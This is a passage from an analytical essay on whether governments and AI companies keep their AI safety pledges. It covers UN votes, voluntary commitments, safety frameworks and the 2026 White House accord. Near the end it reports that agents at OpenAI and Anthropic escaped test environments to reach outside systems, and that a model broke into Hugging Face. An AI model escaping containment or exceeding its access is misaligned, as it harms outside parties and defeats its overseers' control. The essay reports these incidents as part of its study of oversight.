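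Because the members decide by consensus, the final text doesn't show who supported what. A government that dislikes limits can stay quiet as long as another is willing to object. China abstained on the Assembly's text in 2025, so its acceptance of the conference's outcome is not evidence that it had come to favour limits. Objections are better evidence of a government's position. Russia and the United States resisted in both forums, and both have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. Their opposition to new binding rules on autonomous weapons is clearer than their opposition to any other principle in this section.

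### Separating the principle from the forum

A Russian proposal in November 2026 shows how little a vote can reveal about what governments think of a principle in the text. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on governing civilian AI that included a line on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. EconoTimes's *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, though Kommersant gives 42 abstentions.

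The vote mainly shows which governments trust Russia to lead on human rights in AI. It isn't good evidence that the European Union cares less about the subject than North Korea does.

| Principle | Forum | Who signed or voted yes | Who refused | Stated reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear command systems | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | 9 against, including the US, UK, France and Russia; 44 abstained, including China, India and Pakistan | US, UK and France: too little on AI's benefits. Russia: premature, terms undefined. India: needs more discussion |
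| Governments should discuss military AI at the UN | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 167 states | 5 against, including the US and Russia | US: the UN should not control AI |
| Armies use AI responsibly | The Hague, 2023 | About 60, including the US and China | No major power at the summit | None |
| The same, with human control of nuclear decisions | Seoul, 2024 | About 60, including the US | China | None |
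| The same, with 20 principles | A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 | US, China | Participants cited alliance strains, concrete wording and fear of rivals |
| Powerful AI carries serious risks | Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major power at the summit | None |
| AI should be open, inclusive and ethical | Paris, 2025 | About 60, including China | US, UK | UK: unclear on governance, weak on security. US: wary of regulation |
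| AI should be secure and trustworthy | New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No major power | None |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 164 states | 6 against, including the US and Russia; China abstained | US and Russia: existing law is enough |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Weapons convention, 2026 | All members, by consensus | Nobody formally; the US and Russia weakened the text | As above |
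| Civilian AI should respect human rights | UN Second Committee, 2026 | 79 states | 57 against | Objections to the text from the US and EU |

Several governments have declined to support a text whose principle they accept. Britain and France had made human control of nuclear decisions their own policy before they voted against resolution 80/23, and India stated the same principle while abstaining. Their votes were about who should write the rules and how much of their command systems they would have to discuss in public. The European votes against the Russian draft are similar, since the EU has its own law meant to protect fundamental rights from AI.

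Russia is a more worrying case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and the Assembly could quote all of them except Russia as endorsing human control. Russia told the committee that "human control" had no agreed meaning, and Sullivan says that it had opposed similar language in other multilateral bodies. If an insincere government is twice as likely as a sincere one to oppose such language in every forum, an observer who starts with a 50% probability that Russia means to keep the norm should lower it to about 33%. The ratio is a guess, and Russia might still make the promise in a private deal with Washington, as China did.

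The signatures at Bletchley and New Delhi reveal little about governments' intentions, because almost any government would have signed. The A Coruña signatures probably reveal more, since most governments present did not sign, but nobody can yet say how many declined because of the principles.

The nuclear question would be easy to clarify if the resolution came to another vote, because any delegation could ask the Assembly to vote separately on the first paragraph. Britain and France could then support human control while opposing the rest of the text. A government that opposed or abstained on that paragraph as well could no longer blame its vote on the lack of a passage about AI's benefits.

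## Do AI companies keep the safety pledges they all sign?

Outsiders can check at least some of what AI companies promise because the companies publish a good deal about their models, partly to sell them, whereas governments can keep their nuclear command systems secret. Researchers have looked especially closely at eight promises that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

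Biden announced the commitments at a meeting with seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous abilities (*red-teaming*)
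- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what its models can and can't do
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

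The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that never built such a model could hardly break most of the promises. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises. They gave a point only for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

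The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Some promises were much easier to satisfy than others:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
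| Red-teams for every kind of risk on the list | 2 of 16 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real authority | 2 of 16 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

The points for describing what models can do and for joining a forum don't help an observer tell the companies apart. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their models' capabilities, and all 16 earned the forum point by joining the same government-run consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information by letting a government institute test their models, which is more revealing.

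Security for model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

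Companies that signed in July scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of screening. But the companies didn't entirely choose when to sign. In May 2023 the administration had invited the chief executives of just four companies, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those companies later got the four highest scores. An early signature may mainly show that the White House considered a company important.

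Inflection's score supports this reading. The company signed in July and scored 37%, lower than the average September signer. The other six July signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and averaged 74%. Large developers have more staff to write safety documents, regardless of their intentions.

### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

The scores measure published evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company can therefore do more and score lower. If company A does 24 of the 30 scored actions but publishes evidence of only 12, it scores 40%, while company B, which does 15 and publishes evidence of them all, scores 50%. Apple's 13% may reflect secrecy as well as inaction, and Apple had only about five months between signing and the cutoff.

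The scoring could also be generous. A company without audio or image models automatically got the points for labelling their output. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The study also has no *baseline*, an estimate of what the companies would have done without signing. Signing added three points if a typical company would have scored 50% anyway, but 33 points if it would have scored 20%. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they have changed. Scoring developers that didn't sign, such as xAI, on the same indicators would also help, though they would differ from the signers in other ways.

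### The deadline set in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining when it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

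Unlike the 2023 promises, this pledge set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, so anyone could check whether a company had published one. By the time of the Paris summit, ten of the 16 companies had published at least a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. xAI published a draft as the summit opened, said it would finish within three months, and took until August. The latecomers faced no formal penalty. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including two from companies outside the original 16.

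The publication dates help show whether the pledge changed what companies did or mainly attracted those already planning to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so their signatures confirmed a decision they had already made. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs in the week or so before the summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, so the pledge probably changed what these companies published, or at least when.

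Whether the pledge changed anything else depends on what the frameworks contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and one combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or say which abilities would make them pause development.

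Unlike the scores for the 2023 commitments, these don't measure whether a company follows its framework, so a company could score 90% and ignore it. Still, an insincere company has some reason to write a vague framework, because a vague one is hard to break. If a company names the test result at which it will stop, critics can quote that promise later.

### The White House accord of 2026

Donald Trump and six company leaders signed a new safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Several developers had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

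Reports give the document two titles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both describe the same four layers of controls:

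1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

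The accord sets no penalties. Its last paragraph says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that the companies are committed to them either way. Trump described it to reporters as "morally binding." In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" but added that companies can't simply brush such codes aside. A company that signs insincerely loses nothing unless someone discovers a breach.

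The audit is the part most likely to expose a broken pledge, but its terms are loose. Each company chooses its own auditor, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs a monitor to examine only 5% of what its models do, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, which is a good question even though her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

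Signing was also easy because the text came partly from the signers. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg got the idea in a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The text took about a week, compared with about a year for the Lima sentence. The six companies had also already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

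### What a signature beside the president reveals

The signing wasn't unanimous. More than 30 people sat around the table, and the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. Many of the other guests who didn't sign may have had no frontier models to make promises about. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, since both develop models and had signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul.

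A company that meant to ignore the accord had good reasons to sign it. Refusing might have annoyed a president who can affect its chip exports and government contracts. Signing also supported the case against regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

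A company that cares about safety might hesitate to sign if it thinks a weak pledge will delay a strong law. Sincere developers may therefore have been no more likely to sign than insincere ones, so the signatures are very weak evidence of intentions.

The signers' remarks didn't help distinguish them either. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, and Zuckerberg, who had drafted the accord, both called it a start.

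The companies' next steps may be more informative. Trump's AI task force met them on 3 December, and the White House announced that they had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the controls. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

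An insincere company can meet all these dates, because hiring an auditor costs little next to training a frontier model and the contract can limit what the auditor sees. Observers will learn more from whether a company publishes the contract's scope, lets the auditor test unreleased models and publishes the findings unedited. These steps don't seem to be required, so companies may well differ on them.

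### A code that some companies refused

Unlike the White House pledges, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, caused disagreement. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Signers get a simpler way to show that they comply, and the European Commission can check them against specific measures.

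Signatories to the full EU code of practice for general-purpose AI included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, though Google warned that the code and the EU's AI Act could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

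| Company | Score on the 2023 promises | Framework by the Paris summit | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Signed | Attended, didn't sign |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Signed | Attended, didn't sign |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Refused | Signed, and drafted it |
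| xAI | Not a signer | Draft only | Safety chapter only | Signed |

Microsoft and Amazon accepted the more demanding text, so their absence from the easier accord is poor evidence that they care less about safety. Meta accepted only the accord. This is a little worrying, because a company that plans to keep its options open would probably prefer a pledge without enforcement to one backed by a regulator. However, a company that sincerely believes in self-regulation would make the same choices.

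xAI's partial signature is useful for the same reason that a separate vote on one paragraph of a UN resolution would be. Its objections concerned copyright and other rules, and it accepted the safety chapter anyway. Meta could apparently have done the same, so a dislike of the copyright rules can't fully explain its refusal. Another explanation is that Meta had released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. A developer can't monitor or withdraw such a model afterwards, which makes some safety duties much harder to meet.

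If 80% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones would accept the safety chapter, accepting it raises the probability that a developer is sincere from 50% to 57%, and refusing it lowers the probability to 33%. The 60% is high because signing is legally convenient, which attracts insincere companies too. Mistral signed the code although it had missed the Seoul deadline, which suggests that this convenience matters. Refusing doesn't free a company from the Act, so Meta may still follow much the same practices.

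### When the law requires what companies promised

California went further than the code. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law a year before the White House accord and took effect in January 2026. The law effectively makes the central promise from Seoul compulsory for developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

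A published framework is now much weaker evidence of a company's intentions, because insincere companies publish them too. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, if concern for safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing raises a company's image by 20 points when 60% publish voluntarily, but by only 2.5 points when a law brings the share to 95%. Failing to publish then lowers it by 47.5 points instead of 30.

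A law may be worth losing the signal, because it can improve the conduct of companies that were never sincere, and it protects careful companies from rivals that would gain by skipping the work. Observers then have to look elsewhere for evidence of intentions.

The content of a company's safety framework can be evidence of its intentions. California's SB 53 leaves most of that content to the company, but a company that breaks its framework can now be fined. Because of that risk, a specific promise is better evidence than it was in 2024. But companies may also promise less to avoid fines. If a framework becomes vaguer after 2026, an observer can't easily tell whether the company cares less about safety or is trying to reduce its legal risk.

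The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Skipping a month of promised testing might be worth $30 million to a company in a close race, so the fine alone wouldn't deter that company even if the state caught every violation. Lawsuits may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by one of its models, and according to Duball the complaint cites the Californian act alongside the state's computer fraud law.

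Supporting a law before it passes may also signal a company's intentions, since the company is asking to be bound by it. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. But the law also binds competitors, and a company that already publishes a detailed framework has little to change and may welcome a law that makes others do the same work. Its support is therefore informative mainly about provisions it doesn't already meet. Earlier pledges can also help a company shape the law. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules.

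Companies can also do more than the law requires. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to undergo an independent audit. The 2026 accord does require an audit, at least on paper, and its six signers say they will carry one out whether or not a law requires it. The audit therefore gives them a better chance than the accord's other three layers to show that they meant what they signed.

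## What do we learn when a pledge becomes expensive to keep?

The six signers of the White House accord can hire auditors cheaply. Acting on an audit is harder when the auditor finds a fault in a model due for release the following week, and the company's response is then much better evidence of its intentions than its signature was. Some earlier pledges by OpenAI and Anthropic have already become hard to keep.

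### Small loans and a large one

Suppose Ben borrows £10 from Ana five times, repays her each time, and then asks for £5,000. If he is insincere and being able to borrow again is worth about £500 to him, he has reason to repay each £10 loan, but he would gain more by keeping the £5,000.

Suppose also that sincere borrowers repay 98% of small loans, since anyone can forget, and insincere borrowers repay 90%. With large loans, sincere borrowers repay 90%, because a few lose their jobs, and insincere borrowers repay 10%.

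| What Ana has seen | Probability that Ben is sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Five small loans repaid | 60% |
| Five small loans repaid, then the large one | 93% |
| Five small loans repaid, but not the large one | 15% |

Together, the five small repayments have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The large one has a ratio of 9, and it would take about 26 small repayments to match it. Even that estimate is optimistic, because an insincere Ben may have had the £5,000 in mind from the start. He would then take care to repay every small loan, and Ana would learn nothing from those repayments.

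In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. In his models, people can show that they are reliable only through what they do, so they benefit from building a reputation by being reliable. In some situations they also benefit from exploiting the trust they have built.

Reputation has this value only because the other side is unsure. For example, a chain store might have branches in 20 towns, each with a possible competitor. A price war would hurt the store as well as the competitor. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the store won't fight. Everyone can foresee that, so the store gains nothing by fighting in the 19th town either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small doubt about the store's real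 payoffs is enough to make a tough reputation worth defending. An insincere company can likewise keep its pledges for years while outsiders are unsure whether it is sincere.

Whether a loan is large depends on how much Ben hopes to borrow next. If he plans to ask for £100,000 next year, repaying £5,000 is a good investment even if he is insincere. A company may similarly give up a $200 million contract to protect a reputation worth billions.

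AI developers rarely choose to face a test that requires a large sacrifice. Rosenstock (2023) notes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that signals requiring such a sacrifice may be incompatible with competing successfully.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

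Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Press reports that month, citing people close to the team, said that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. It did not publish figures showing how much computing power the team received.

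Keeping the promise would have taken chips from the groups that train and run OpenAI's products. But the promise was less generous than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

An insincere company could easily have made this promise, since the announcement was also a recruitment drive and came in the same month as the first White House commitments. A sincere company might also have fallen short during a chip shortage, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Still, a company that meant the promise would probably have kept the team going, or at least shown what it had spent.

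The company's intentions may also have changed. Sutskever lost his board seat after a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, so one of the people most committed to the promise had little say in whether OpenAI kept it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling its models' most dangerous abilities. It said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework remains in use, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

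When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exceptions to this commitment grew. The policy's first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". The second, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

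On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped the general commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

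Anthropic kept its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. In April it clarified in its log of changes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but this does not oblige it to pause.

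Anthropic argues in its defence that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had also planned some protections that no single company could achieve alone. Its announcement of the change (Anthropic, 2026) cites a RAND report that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

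Williams and Freund broadly accept this defence. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, because they think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

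In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than silently breaking the promise later, but argues that Anthropic still broke a promise people had relied on. Before the change, an Anthropic researcher told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and other staff described the policy as binding. Critics held back and some people made career decisions on that basis. The escape clause doesn't fully answer this complaint, because it described an emergency, while the new policy makes going ahead the normal case.

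In the loan example, Ben has told Ana before the £5,000 is due that he will repay it only if her other borrowers repay theirs. The warning helps her, but she lent the money on different terms.

Conditional promises can be more informative about a company's sincerity than unconditional ones. Suppose that when pausing becomes expensive, 20% of sincere companies would keep an unconditional promise to pause, and the other 80% would decide that pausing alone makes the world less safe. If 2% of insincere companies would also keep it, breaking the promise lowers the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 45%. Now suppose 90% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would keep a promise to pause if their rivals do. Breaking that promise lowers the probability from 50% to 10%, and keeping it raises the probability to 90%.

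But a conditional promise is tested only when its condition arises. With these figures, observers learn less on average from the conditional promise than from the unconditional one if the condition arises in fewer than one in eight of the cases where the unconditional promise would have applied. A company that decides for itself whether the condition has arisen can also avoid the test by saying it hasn't.

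An insincere company would have had good reasons to make the same revision as Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had passed a threshold for automating AI research. Passing it would have obliged the company to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks, and the new policy removed that threshold. Liability would have been another reason, because Californian law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

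The revision brought Anthropic bad headlines, and a company that cared only about appearances might have kept the pledge's wording and interpreted its thresholds leniently. The revision is therefore only mild evidence against Anthropic's commitment to pausing. OpenAI's clause is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI kept its safeguards as the default. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so they learned little from the change.

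### Anthropic and the Department of War

On the day Anthropic published its new policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about a different pledge. Hegseth's department used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

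In January Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. At the meeting he gave Amodei three days to accept that term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a federal appeals court's opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't oppose them in principle, and he said Anthropic had offered to help the department improve its reliability. He listed the department's threats in the same statement, so he expected refusing to harm the company.

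The most visible cost was a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude for defence work, so the dispute hurt some of Anthropic's customers too.

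The courts have disagreed about the label, which the department applied under two different laws. In August 2026 a California judge found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

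An insincere company might also have refused. Refusing could help it recruit AI researchers, who care about military uses. In the week of the dispute, more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune (2026). Refusing could also protect its reputation with customers at home and abroad, and spare it liability for letting an unreliable product choose targets. But accepting would have been easier, and Anthropic could have signed the department's wording and announced that its values hadn't changed. The refusal is fairly strong evidence that it meant these two limits.

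Keeping an expensive pledge is much weaker evidence of a company's sincerity about its other pledges than about that one. In the same week, Anthropic kept one pledge at considerable expense and gave up another before it became expensive. A company can be sincere about surveillance and insincere about pausing, or the reverse, so observers should judge each pledge separately.

Rosenstock points out that one signal can mean different things to different audiences. People who worry about surveillance could take Anthropic's refusal as a reason to trust the company, while the department took it as a reason for distrust. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

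### What OpenAI said it would refuse, and what it signed

On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department. He said it included human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would refuse: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It adds that several other leading developers generally share these limits.

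The contract nevertheless lets the department use OpenAI's systems "for all lawful purposes", which is close to the term Anthropic had refused. Its clause on autonomous weapons bars the systems from independently directing them only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

OpenAI argues that technical controls protect its limits better than contract terms do. It runs the models on its own cloud systems and not on drones or other devices, keeps its safety filters, and involves its own cleared staff. It could also end the contract after a violation. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. But in the wording it published, only the directive on autonomous weapons carries a version date.

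The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof that the deal respects the company's limits, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms. They prohibit deliberately tracking Americans, including by using personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

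A sincere company could have signed this contract if it trusted its own controls, but an insincere one would certainly have wanted to sign it too, because it brought in government business and let the company claim the same principles as its rival. The additional terms are slight evidence that OpenAI was sincere, though it obtained them after public criticism, when leaving the contract unchanged might have hurt its reputation more than amending it.

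OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and said publicly that Anthropic didn't deserve the supply chain label. OpenAI gave up little by making those statements, but they helped a competitor, and an insincere company would have had no obvious reason to do that unless it feared the same treatment later.

The comparison between the two companies is imperfect because OpenAI had not faced a public ultimatum, and the department may have accepted conditions from OpenAI that it would have rejected from Anthropic. Nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI would have done if the department had insisted that it remove its safety filters.

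### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was practising searches during training, restricted to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any internal use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

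The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. In August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Altman presented the August slowdown as a promise kept, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outstripped safety (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September because the summer's security upgrades had proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

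The pause delayed OpenAI's models and forced it to leave chips idle or use them for something else. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a further, continuing demand on its compute. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so the pause hardly affected current revenue.

OpenAI explained that its argument for the safety of the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption had failed, so continuing would have meant training without the argument. This is a good reason, and an insincere company would have had others:

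- *Liability.* OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over an agent that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Another break-in during training that it knew to be insecure would have been very hard to defend in court.
- *Reputation.* The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike scandals.
- *Convenience.* It had to repair the filter anyway, and a model with access to the internet might have leaked the company's secrets.

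The pause therefore only slightly raises the probability that OpenAI will put safety before speed. A pause of several months while a rival was overtaking OpenAI would be far better evidence.

Anthropic had a comparable problem that summer. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems, according to 北京商报. It moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. In August it had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That conclusion would have suited an insincere company, but a sincere one with good safeguards could also have reached it.

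Anthropic's disclosure may be more informative than its decision not to pause. The two companies whose systems its models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. An insincere developer might have kept quiet, although it too would have had reasons to tell them, because someone might have found out later and California requires developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI also published details of an incident that outsiders might never have noticed.

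### The same test for both companies

The figures below are rough judgements about how many sincere and insincere companies would have done the same thing in the same position. Each row starts from a 50% probability that the company is sincere about that particular pledge.

| What the company did | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Probability afterwards |
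|---|---|---|---|
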